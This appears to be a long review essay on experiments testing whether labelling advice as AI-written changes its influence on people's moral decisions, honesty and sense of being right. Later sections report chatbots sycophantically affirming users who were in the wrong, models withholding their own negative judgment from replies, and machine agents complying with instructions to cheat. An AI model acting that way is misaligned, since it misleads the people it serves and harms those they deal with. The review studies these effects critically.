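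*Deontological* advice, which appeals to duties and rules such as a duty not to kill, raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75% under the AI label and 78% under the human label, compared with a group that got no advice. Utilitarian advice had no clear effect under either label. Wolff suggests that spelling out the case for a sacrifice reminds people of what they dislike about it. That explanation fits poorly with the May 2023 trolley results, in which advice to push the man worked about equally well with and without an argument.

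Some of the dilemmas were also poor tests of moral advice. Wolff included three "nonmoral" choices for comparison, such as whether to take a train or a bus, and dropped one because nearly everyone gave the same answer. The other two stayed in the main analysis, where one of the options still counts as "deontological", although that label has no clear meaning for a choice between a train and a bus.

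Wolff's regression estimates a near-zero difference between the advisers. In percentage points, the 95% interval for the label effect runs from about −3 to +8, which is good evidence against an absolute reduction as large as the 11 points in the trolley experiments. But a label can only remove influence that the advice already has. If it removed a fifth of a 10-point influence, the effect would be 2 points, which this experiment could not distinguish from zero.

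The second experiment used everyday conflicts between helping someone and suiting oneself. Here advice swayed choices in both directions. Compared with no advice, altruistic advice cut the odds of a selfish choice by 25% when it came from an AI and by 39% when it came from people. Selfish advice raised those odds by 65% when it came from an AI and by 46% when it came from people. Overall, AI and human advice had about the same influence.

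Wolff reports one exception. In dilemmas about strangers, participants were more inclined to follow altruistic advice from people than from an AI (p = 0.006 for the interaction between adviser and type of advice). Wolff reads this as a sign that human advice carries more social authority. But overall, the human label raised advice-following only from 56.1% to 58.3%. Most of the interaction must therefore come from participants choosing altruism more often under the human label, whichever choice the advice recommended. This is case A in the earlier example, where the label shifts the average verdict but barely changes the advice's influence. Perhaps the mention of other people reminded participants of what others would think of them.

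### Advisers who disagree, and advice that comes late

Someone who asks ChatGPT about a moral dilemma may well ask a friend too. In Wolff's third experiment, each participant saw advice from an AI and a human side by side. When the advisers agreed, participants moved strongly toward the shared recommendation. When the advisers disagreed, participants sided with the AI in 361 decisions and with the human in 352.

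This is a demanding test because participants see both labels and can act directly on any preference for one adviser. If the two advisers' influences simply add up, the split implies a difference of about 1 point in the AI's favour. The margin of error is about 7 points either way if the 713 decisions are treated as independent, though they were not quite independent because the same person could contribute several. On average, then, the label did not work as a tie-breaker. But an even split can hide opposing preferences, and Wolff found some. Participants sided with the AI more often when they found its advice helpful, and in the sacrificial dilemmas they sided with the human more often when that person shared their gender.

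In the fourth experiment, participants made a decision before hearing the advice. This matters for chatbots because many people who ask them a moral question are already leaning toward an answer. When the advice opposed their first decision, participants changed 36 of 275 decisions (13.1%) under the AI label and 49 of 294 (16.7%) under the human label. The 3.6-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it could easily be chance. The AI rate was about four-fifths of the human rate, the same proportion as in the pooled trolley results.

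Wolff concludes from a regression that the adviser made no difference (p = 0.50). However, that regression controls for how helpful each participant found the advice. If a machine label makes people find the same advice less helpful and then ignore it, the label's effect will appear in the coefficient for helpfulness instead of the one for the label.

The timing of the advice seems to matter far more than its source. Of the 103 participants who first refused to push the man off the footbridge and then read advice to push him, only 5 changed their minds. In the trolley experiments, where the advice came first, around 70% of participants whom ChatGPT advised to push him said pushing was right. The samples and wording differ, so timing can't explain the whole contrast, but a verdict someone has already given is evidently hard to change.

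The dissertation's figures don't support its further claim that people who kept their decision still moved toward the advice on a sliding scale. They cover only cases in which the advice opposed the first decision, so everyone who read utilitarian advice had started on the deontological side, and everyone who read deontological advice had started on the utilitarian side. After the advice, the group that read utilitarian advice was still more deontological by 34 to 45 points on a scale of about 100, a gap that mostly reflects where people began.

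Across the four experiments, Wolff finds "no meaningful differences" between the advisers. A safer conclusion is that any difference is small in absolute terms, because the advice itself moved people much less than in the trolley experiments. These results are consistent with a machine label reducing the advice's influence by a fifth or not at all.

### Crowds, robots and long conversations

One recent experiment found a clear difference between human and machine sources. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's classic conformity studies, in which actors all give the same wrong answer before the real participant speaks. They divided 165 people in Russia into four groups of about 41 and gave them 18 dilemmas. The first group joined a video call with six actors. The second heard answers from what they believed was an autonomous AI but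 was actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice. The third heard the supposed AI add a sentence or two of philosophical justification to its answers. The fourth answered without outside influence. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the supposed AI gave answers that most people would reject.

The AI that gave no reasons swayed people much less than the human majority did (d = 0.83). The gap was smaller for the AI that gave reasons, and it was not significant (d = 0.22, p = 0.60). Venerina and colleagues call this "functional equivalence", but with groups of this size the interval for the gap runs from about −0.2 to 0.65, so a moderate human advantage is still quite possible.

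The comparison is flawed as evidence about labels because it sets six people against one machine, which tests numbers as well as source. A single person might have swayed participants no more than the bare AI did. The crowd also seems to have changed what people said more than what they believed. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the answers the same participants entered on private forms, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the bare AI. One participant in the bare AI group said, "A crowd might judge me." A machine may exert less pressure because it can't do much to embarrass anyone, but that is little evidence about whether its advice is less convincing.

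The measure of conformity is also hard to interpret. Venerina and colleagues measured how far each participant's answers were from "predicted" answers, which they derived from the group without outside influence, and counted a small distance as conformity. But they wrote the scripted answers to contradict that group, so a small distance should mean the participant resisted. The interviews do support their reading, since people in the bare AI group tended to dismiss the machine as undertrained and keep their own view. Even so, the published definition makes the direction of the result less certain.

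The Russian participants had only just met their AI, and familiarity might make a machine's advice more welcome or expose its limits. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested advisers that people knew well. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked through command exercises, 41 with a talking humanoid robot as their assistant and 21 with a human. They then faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians and none of the soldiers to saving all the soldiers and none of the civilians. The options that spared civilians led to more deaths in total, up to 6 million compared with 4 million.

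Each cadet chose once without advice, then again after the assistant recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible. In the robot group, 20 of 41 cadets changed their answer (48.8%), and in the human group, 10 of 21 did (47.6%). These percentages are nearly identical, but with so few cadets, the true difference could be as large as about 25 percentage points in either direction. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again.

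Tossell and colleagues planned an equivalence test, but set its limits at 0.75 points either side of zero on the five-point scale. The advice moved the median answer by one point. With limits that wide, they could declare the robot and the human equivalent even if one had several times the other's influence.

The same assistant then made the opposite recommendation, to protect civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers the first time changed them again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original answer. A change of verdict right after advice may therefore be short-lived, at least when another recommendation follows immediately. This result is more informative about the effect of advice than about the effect of knowing its source.

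Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether chatbots can change moral judgments lastingly. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with one that kept to neutral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above the midpoint of 5, and for a stricter view if it was below.

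Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the ratings the chatbot had tried to lower fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and were at 6.81 at the follow-up. Only 26 of them had ratings it had tried to raise, and the average of those went from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Ratings of the cases in the neutral conversations barely changed. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot but not what it was trying to do, and they found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one.

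Part of this might have happened without the chatbot's influence. When people rate the same thing twice, high ratings tend to fall and low ratings tend to rise, because some of the first answers were extreme by chance. The chatbot always pushed ratings in these same directions. The neutral cases are an imperfect check, since their average was close to the middle of the scale, where these changes would cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out.

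They also suggest that a chatbot's influence may outlast a human's, because earlier research found that conformity to other people fades within about three days. But those studies used different methods, and no participant in the Hong Kong experiment discussed the cases with a human. The experiment gives some reason to think that people can know they are talking to a machine and still hold a changed moral view two weeks later. It doesn't show whether the same arguments from a person would have changed their views more, or for longer.

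## Does naming the machine change how honestly people act?

When people could earn money by lying, advice to lie made them less honest, and telling them that an AI had written the advice did not noticeably weaken the effect. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) reports the main experiment, which, unlike the trolley experiments, measured what people did when their choice affected their earnings.

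### The die-rolling experiment

Each participant rolled a die in private and reported the result. A one was worth £0.50, a two £1, and so on up to £3 for a six. The researchers paid this money to a randomly chosen tenth of participants, on top of the £1.20 that everyone received. They couldn't tell whether any one person had lied, but honest reports should average about 3.5 across a group, so a higher average suggests that some people lied.

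The human advice came from 367 people recruited online. Some would earn £3 if a reader of their advice reported honestly, and the others would earn it if the reader reported a six. Neither group was allowed to mention this incentive. Leib and colleagues then trained GPT-J, a small open-source language model, on these texts to write both kinds of advice. Two coders checked that the texts were coherent and gave clear advice, and the researchers drew 20 texts of each kind from the people and 20 of each kind from the model.

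The main sample was a separate group of 1,817 people, about 200 in each of nine conditions. In eight conditions, they read one piece of advice, which encouraged either honesty or dishonesty and came from either a person or GPT-J. Half learned the true source, while the other half read that there was a 50% chance of each. People in the ninth condition got no advice, and their reports averaged 3.99, so some were already lying.

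The table gives the average reports in the other eight. Influence here is the average after advice for dishonesty minus the average after advice for honesty. (Three of the averages are worked out from the published regression, and influence is calculated before rounding.)

| Who wrote the advice | What readers knew | After advice for honesty | After advice for dishonesty | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
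| GPT-J | An AI wrote it | 4.07 | 4.62 | 0.54 |
| A person | A person wrote it | 3.88 | 4.59 | 0.71 |
| GPT-J | 50% chance of each | 4.01 | 4.60 | 0.59 |
| A person | 50% chance of each | 3.93 | 4.59 | 0.66 |

Advice to be dishonest raised the average by about 0.6, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Advice to be honest made no detectable difference, although people could have been more honest. In the bridge dilemma, by contrast, advice moved verdicts in both directions.

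The advisers earned their bonus only if the reader claimed a six, which may have affected the result. Leib and colleagues therefore ran four more conditions with advice from people who would earn whatever the reader earned, and from a model trained on that advice. The averages were again higher than without advice, though in one of the two AI conditions the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

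### How much could the label have mattered?

Leib and colleagues conclude that knowing the advice came from an AI made people neither less nor more likely to follow it. In their main test, the gap in influence between AI and human advice did not differ significantly between readers who knew the source and those who did not (p = 0.735). They report that Bayesian analyses support the same conclusion.

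But this test is imprecise. The estimated label effect is −0.10 points on the die, with a 95% interval from −0.68 to 0.48. The advice's influence was about 0.6 or 0.7 points, so on this test alone, naming the machine could have removed nearly all of it or increased it by more than half.

Since only advice for dishonesty had any effect, it is more informative to compare responses to that advice alone. Readers who knew an AI had written it reported 4.62 on average, and readers who knew a person had written it reported 4.59, with a margin of error on the difference of roughly 0.3 points either way. The two sets of texts were different, but they seem to have been equally persuasive, because they produced almost identical averages when readers did not know the source. The advice raised reports by about 0.6 points, so the AI label is unlikely to have removed much more than half of that increase.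 A label that removed a fifth, as in the pooled trolley results, would lower the average by only 0.12 points, which an experiment of this size would probably not detect.

The closest comparison to a disclosure law is between readers who knew that GPT-J had written the advice and readers who did not. After advice that encouraged dishonesty, the two groups' averages differed by only 0.02. However, Leib and colleagues had told the second group that there was an even chance the writer was an AI, because people who were told nothing might have assumed a human author. This made the experiment cleaner, but it means that the comparison shows only the effect of moving from even odds to certainty.

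The labels also made the two advisers sound rather alike, which may have narrowed any difference between them. The human was "another participant", with no special authority, and the AI was described as having learned from other participants' advice.

### Advice as an excuse

Before the experiment, any of three results was plausible. People might follow human advice more, because it is better evidence of what other humans find socially acceptable. They might follow the AI more, because it was trained on many people's writing and so might seem to represent more than one person's opinion. Or the source might not matter, because someone tempted to lie mainly wants an excuse, which either source can provide.

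The results fit the third possibility best. People already know that claiming a false six is a lie, but advice can make the lie easier to justify to themselves, which would explain why only the advice for dishonesty worked. After the task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how justifiable it was to report a higher number than they had rolled. Among those who knew the source, the average was 41 after advice for dishonesty and 28 after advice for honesty, and the difference was about the same for the AI and the human adviser. Participants also gave the two advisers nearly equal responsibility for what they reported (28 for the AI and 27 for the human, on a scale where 100 means that the adviser is fully responsible).

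These ratings came after the reports, so they may be rationalizations. Someone who had just claimed a false six had a motive to call it justifiable. Leib and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the ratings explain the behaviour.

If advice worked as an excuse here, the result may not apply to questions where people don't know what is right. A woman deciding whether to tell her brother about his wife's affair wants to get it right, so she has more reason to care whose judgment she is relying on than someone looking for an excuse.

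### What real money adds and leaves out

The die-rolling task shows how people act when lying pays and they think no one is watching. Leib and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who lied in such tasks were also more likely to ride public transport without paying and to miss work without a reason.

The stakes were small, though. A participant who rolled a one and claimed a six stood to gain £2.50, but had only a one-in-ten chance of being paid, so the lie was worth 25p on average. People might be more selective about which advisers they listen to if they could lose a job or a marriage.

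The task also had no victim whom the participant knew. Lying took money from a research budget, and no friend or relative would find out. Most moral questions people bring to chatbots involve a particular person whose feelings and likely reaction matter. A human adviser may know that person, or at least know what it is like to be betrayed, so a machine label could matter more in these cases, but the die-rolling results provide no evidence either way.

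An earlier experiment by the same team gave participants a partner, though only a stranger. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), the first player in each pair rolled a die and reported the result to the second, who then did the same. They earned money only if their reports matched, and more for higher numbers, so a lie by the first player could benefit both. The advice came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When first players did not know the source, their reports averaged 4.99 after AI advice encouraging dishonesty, compared with 4.22 after AI advice encouraging honesty and 4.22 with no advice. Again, telling players the source made no significant difference (p = 0.599). The two experiments found the same result with different models and tasks, but both models were far weaker than current chatbots, and participants read a short text without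 being able to ask the model questions.

### Advisers who deserve distrust

Besides the fact that an adviser is a machine, the source of its moral judgments can be a reason for caution. In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) tested whether people take that source into account. All participants received a flat $1.25 for judging imaginary cases, so their answers didn't affect their pay. The cases involved a friend. In one, a recruiter must choose between a friend and a better-qualified stranger. In the others, a prosecutor decides whose firm to raid, and a health official decides who gets the next place on a list for a donated kidney.

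An adviser told participants that favouring the friend was either acceptable or unacceptable. Participants then marked on a 100-point scale how strongly they leaned towards the stranger. The analysis covered 1,593 US residents across three experiments. The table counts everyone on the friend's side of the midpoint as favouring the friend.

| Adviser | Favour the friend after "acceptable" | Favour the friend after "unacceptable" | Influence |
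|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 43% | 23% | 20 points |
| Algorithm imitating impartial humans | 34% | 20% | 14 points |
| Algorithm whose basis is unknown | 32% | 21% | 11 points |
| Convicted criminal | 27% | 28% | −1 point |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 36% | 15% | 21 points |

Participants ignored the convict but followed an algorithm that imitated convicts about as much as they followed an impartial human. On the 100-point scale, the algorithm's advice shifted answers by 17.5 points and the convict's by 1.6, a difference of about 16 points (95% interval about 6 to 26). The machine label was clearly associated with more influence here because people distrusted the human alternative.

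This comparison is weaker than it looks because people were not randomly assigned to an adviser. Krügel and colleagues ran the algorithm conditions first and the human convict conditions afterwards. About 64% of the people advised by the convict were men, compared with about 40% of those advised by the algorithm. After adjusting for sex, age and several attitudes, the researchers still found a difference of 14 points, but the groups could have differed in ways they did not measure.

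Krügel and colleagues conclude that people trust AI advisers too readily. Participants may have failed to apply what they read about the algorithm's training. But they could also have reasoned that an algorithm trained on many convicts averages out individual faults, or that nobody would put such an algorithm in a recruiter's office unless it worked. Krügel and colleagues themselves point out that a criminal may know what is right and still not do it.

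The comparison between the two impartial advisers was properly randomized. The algorithm's influence was 3.4 points lower than the human's on the 100-point scale, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Since the human's influence was only 16 points, labeling the adviser an algorithm could have cut its influence by more than half or increased it.

Participants also seemed unaware of how much the advice had influenced them. About three-quarters said they would have made the same judgment without it, but more than half thought most other participants would have judged differently.

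### Sharing a decision with a machine

A machine can also take part in a decision itself. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) studied this with a game in *Algorithms as partners in crime*. The slides of their talk *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023) describe the rules. One player asks for part of a sum of ten, and a second player keeps the rest. The first player's partner, either an algorithm or a third person, also makes a request, and only the lower request counts, so either of them can protect the second player by asking for little.

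When people made their request first, they asked for about as much whether the partner who might correct them was a machine or a human. When the algorithm went first and asked for too much, people tended to take advantage. They raised their own requests when they knew the algorithm would not limit them, even though they could have asked for only what they thought was fair. For example, if the algorithm asked for eight, a person who thought three was fair could ask for three, and three would count.

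This is a warning about relying on people to correct a machine's unethical decisions, but it isn't evidence that machines corrupt people more than humans do. The slides compare these requests with those of people who acted alone or went before the algorithm, but not with those of people who had a greedy human partner, who might have had the same effect. In a related game where two partners jointly decided how to divide money, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) found that people felt no less responsible or guilty when their partner was a machine.

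### Getting a machine to do the lying

A person who takes advice from a machine still has to tell the lie themselves, while a person who delegates the task can leave the lying to the machine. Advice and delegation are easy to confuse because the same chatbot can suggest what to write on a tax return or fill it in. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) separates them. In one condition, participants could override the prices an algorithm suggested, and in another, adopting the algorithm meant handing over the decision.

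Delegation appears to be the greater danger to honesty. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct human or machine agents on tasks in which cheating paid. Honesty depended heavily on how people gave the instructions. When they could only set the machine a vague goal such as maximizing earnings, 16% stayed honest, according to Discover Magazine's *AI Supports Dishonesty in Humans, Making It Easier for Users to Cheat*. When they chose examples of past behaviour for the machine to learn from, fewer than half stayed honest. Both methods let people get the machine to cheat without asking it to. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that this happened whether people chose to delegate or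 had to.

When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A human agent may refuse to cheat, and delegating to a compliant machine removes that check. An AI label would not restore it, since people who delegate to a machine already know it is one. Köbis and colleagues had more success with explicit prohibitions on cheating in the particular task, which made the machines less compliant but usually did not stop them altogether.

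## Does an AI label weaken a chatbot's assurance that you were right?

When a chatbot takes someone's side after a quarrel, an AI label makes the reply less comforting but doesn't seem to make the person much less sure they were right. The most direct experiment found no significant difference between reassurance attributed to an AI and the same reassurance attributed to a person, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference.

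### How validation differs from advice

Most advice helps people decide what to do. *Validation* means telling people that what they did or felt was justified, often after the event. Suppose a man shouts at his sister for arriving late to their father's birthday dinner, then asks ChatGPT whether he was wrong. He probably hopes to hear that he wasn't. If ChatGPT tells him he wasn't, he keeps the view he hoped was right, but he may become more sure of it and feel less need to apologize.

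The weight of advice can't measure this change, so researchers ask people to rate how much they were in the right and how willing they are to make amends.

A reply can also validate someone while disagreeing with what they say. If the man writes "I think I did something wrong" and ChatGPT answers "You did what's right for you", it contradicts his statement but approves of what he did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues cite such replies in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) to explain why they look at whether a chatbot affirms the user, not only at whether it agrees with the user's claims. They also point out that people like to think of themselves as generous and honourable, so they tend to seek out replies that let them. An AI label may give the man a reason to doubt ChatGPT's reassurance, but he has a motive to ignore the label.

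### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with and affirm its users even when they are wrong. In a March 2026 article in Science, Cheng and colleagues measured it in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by counting how often each model endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

| Material | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by the models, on average |
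|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 48% more than people |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a signature | No figure given | 47% |

Overall, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points, not a ratio, because the article's chart for the advice requests shows each model's difference from the human rate of 39%. If so, the models endorsed roughly 87% of the actions in those requests.

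The rates cover only replies that took a clear position. On the advice requests, the typical model did so in about 885 of 3,027 cases, so the figures don't mean that a chatbot approves of nearly everything people tell it. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues chose posts where the community had ruled against the author. Reddit users have their own norms and biases, but the finding held when the researchers used judgments from paid online raters instead.

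Sycophancy persists in newer models. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One test gave a model the same conflict twice, told from opposite sides. In one example, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and then the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A model that tells both of them they did nothing wrong is favouring whoever is asking. DeepSeek did this in 43% of conflicts on its website and in 82.3% through its interface for software developers.

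Klem and Peters generally found more sycophancy on the websites ordinary people use than through the developer interfaces most researchers use, though DeepSeek's result on this test was an exception. Published figures may therefore understate the sycophancy the public sees.

Models can also judge a user to be wrong without saying so in the reply. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent evaluations of Reddit posts with their replies to the people who wrote them. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a model's evaluation found the poster wrong, its reply often left that out.

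### The same reassurance from a person or an AI

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the named source matters in an experiment with 801 people in the United States. Each participant imagined being the author of one of four Reddit posts. The community had judged all four authors to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the authors. Participants then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the community. Half thought the reply came from another person and half thought it came from an AI, though an AI had written all the replies.

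The influence of the advice here is the difference in ratings between people who read the affirming reply and people who read the critical one. The figures below are in scale points. The first two ratings run from 1 to 7, and the measure of repair combines willingness to apologize, act to make things better, and change something about oneself.

| Rating | Affirming reply compared with critical reply | Human label compared with AI label |
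|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +1.55 | No significant effect |
| Willingness to make repairs | −1.04 | No significant effect |
| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.68 | +1.09 |
| Trust in the adviser's performance | +0.68 | +0.56 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.90 | +0.64 |
| Likelihood of returning to the adviser | +0.96 | +0.67 |

The affirming reply made participants feel much more in the right (95% interval 1.21 to 1.88) and much less willing to make repairs (−1.36 to −0.71). They rated the adviser lower on every measure when it was labeled an AI rather than a person, and the AI label lowered their moral trust in it by more than taking their side raised it. But the label did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to make repairs, and it did not significantly alter the affirming reply's effect on either.

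Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that disclosing AI authorship doesn't reduce the effect of sycophancy. The main article gives no interval for the label effect, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. In a companion experiment with 800 people, the interval around the effect on rightness implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. With four groups of about 200 people, the label effect would then have a margin of error of about 0.45 points.

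If the label had removed half of the 1.55-point effect, the experiment would very probably have detected it. But a reduction of a fifth, as in the pooled trolley results, would be only 0.31 points, which an experiment of this size would usually miss.

"Another person" carries no special authority that could have favoured the human label, unlike the "moral advisor" in the trolley experiments. Tone didn't seem to matter either. In another experiment, with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues gave some of the AI's replies a warm, humanlike style and others a neutral, machinelike one, and found no significant difference in how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

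No group read a neutral reply, so the data don't show how much of the 1.55 points came from reassurance making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues left one out partly because people often took neutral wording as approval. A chatbot that avoids taking sides may therefore still leave users feeling vindicated.

Participants were also judging a quarrel they had only imagined. In the companion experiment, people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. The affirming AI left them feeling more in the right than the critical one did, by 1.03 points, and less willing to make repairs, by 0.49 points. These effects are smaller, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own lives than about a stranger's story. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but it still affected how they saw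 a real quarrel. Because no one thought they were talking to a person, the experiment can't show whether the same words from a person would have had more effect.

### Warnings above a live chat

Besides identifying a chatbot as an AI, a label can warn that it is sycophantic. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether such a warning helps people resist sycophancy. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Each participant saw one of four versions of the chat window, assigned at random.

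The first group saw no label. The second saw a banner above the chat throughout that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third group's banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth group saw the same warning plus a sentence about the harm such validation does to relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Both warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Moral trust fell by 0.18 standard deviations under the shorter warning and 0.16 under the longer one. People also found the chatbot less objective, trusted its performance less and said they were less likely to use it again, with falls of 0.11 to 0.15. The statistical evidence for some of these shifts may be weaker than reported. The paper reports p = 0.012 for the fall in perceived objectivity under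 the longer warning, but a fall of 0.11 with about 650 people per group should give a p-value near 0.05.

None of the banners had a statistically significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make repairs. The next table gives the estimates in Cohen's d with 95% intervals, signed so that a positive number means the banner helped.

| Banner | Less sure of being in the right | More willing to make repairs |
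|---|---|---|
| AI, not human | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy warning | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Sycophancy warning with harms | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to accept that a banner gave no meaningful protection if the upper end of its interval was below 0.15. Two of the six results clearly meet that limit, both for repair: the plain AI banner (0.14) and the warning with harms (0.09). The plain banner's effect on rightness is borderline, because its upper end rounds to exactly 0.15. The other three results leave a small benefit possible. The sycophancy warning could have made people less sure they were right by up to 0.19 and more willing to make repairs by up to 0.17, and the warning with harms could have made them less sure they were right by up to 0.20.

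Even benefits this small could matter, because the harm they would offset isn't very large either. The intervals in Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment imply that the affirming AI, compared with the critical one, raised people's sense of being right by a d of about 0.64 and cut their willingness to make repairs by about 0.26. A warning that made people 0.20 less sure they were right would undo almost a third of the first effect, and one that made them 0.17 more willing to make repairs would undo about two-thirds of the second. Even the plain AI banner, which passed the test for repair, could have undone about half. The limit of 0.15 is quite generous for repair because it exceeds half of the harm that the warnings are supposed to prevent.

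Ibrahim and colleagues describe a gap between how people perceive an AI and how much it influences them. The gap may exist partly because the sycophancy warning reduced trust by only 0.18 standard deviations. If a fall of one standard deviation in trust makes people 0.3 standard deviations less sure they were right, the warning would make them only about 0.05 standard deviations less sure, which the experiment could not have distinguished from zero. Warnings that reduced trust by much more might have a detectable effect on people's verdicts.

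The experiment also had no group that talked with a non-sycophantic chatbot, so it can't measure how much the chatbot influenced people under each banner. A warning that mentions being wrong might make people doubt themselves whatever the chatbot says. That would look like protection from sycophancy, even if the chatbot influenced them as much as it would have without the warning. Because it lacked a non-sycophantic chatbot, the experiment also can't show how the warnings would affect people when the chatbot deserved to be believed. Some people who ask whether they were at fault were in fact treated badly, and a warning could make them dismiss correct reassurance.

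The plain AI banner was probably only a reminder, like the label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people would react to the same replies if they thought a person was writing them.

### What an AI label does to comfort

Labels have a clearer effect on how supportive a reply feels. In an early experiment in *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply written by either an AI or a human. The reply was labeled as coming from an AI or a human, regardless of who had written it. People felt more heard when the reply was actually written by an AI rather than a human, but believing that it came from an AI made them feel less heard.

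According to the researchers' university (USC, 2024), the two effects roughly cancelled out. People who knowingly receive an AI's reply may therefore feel about as heard as people who knowingly receive a human's. The penalty was smaller among people with a more positive attitude to AI, so it may shrink as chatbots become more familiar. The humans in the experiment had no training in giving support, and the AI's advantage might have been smaller over a counsellor or a close friend.

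*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the penalty in nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, and the researchers varied only the label. People rated replies with a human label as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones after reading them. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used an AI to help write the reply also found it less empathic.

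In one of these studies, participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds while they believed either another participant or an AI was writing to them. They rated the reply as more empathic when it was labeled human (d = 0.34). Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a different AI model and 272 participants and found a d of 0.47. Average ratings were high under both labels, at 9.15 out of 10 for the supposed human and 8.46 for the AI.

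The penalty also depends on what the reply offers. Rubin and colleagues found that it applied mainly to replies that stressed sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. When Zhao asked about three parts of empathy separately, people thought the AI shared their feelings less and cared less, but the difference in how well it understood them was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.078). *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found a similar split. People rated identical advice as less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) when they thought an AI had written it, but found it equally easy to understand.

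One explanation for the penalty is that people value human sympathy partly because the person offering it gives something up, such as an hour spent listening. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong describes empathy as building a relationship in which each person can turn to the other later. A chatbot gives up nothing by listening, so the man who shouted at his sister can't take its sympathy as a sign that someone will stand by him.

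Some studies find that AI replies keep their advantage even when labeled. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that outside readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, and Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, note that this held whether or not the replies were labeled. In their own experiments, people chose between decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI", and the replies were truthfully labeled. People chose the human deck more often, but when they chose the AI, they rated its replies higher and felt more heard. Because participants picked the source themselves, these ratings may partly reflect who chose the AI and when. Still, they suggest that people can take comfort in a reply they know came from a machine.

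### Less comfort, equal conviction

A reply after a quarrel usually offers sympathy and an argument that you were right, and an AI label can take away much of the sympathy without weakening the argument. If ChatGPT tells the man that it is sorry his evening was spoiled, the words comfort him only to the extent that he thinks someone is sorry. If it also points out that he had reminded his sister twice about the time, he can check that against his own memory, and it counts in his favour whoever mentions it.

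Cheng and colleagues' results fit this account. Participants rated the AI more than a point lower than the human on moral trust, which covered qualities such as being genuine, considerate and full of goodwill, yet the label had no significant effect on how right they felt. Sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person's perspective less often than critical replies did. A man who reads only about his own reasons may become surer of himself without feeling close to the adviser, and labeling the reply as AI-written does not add his sister's perspective.

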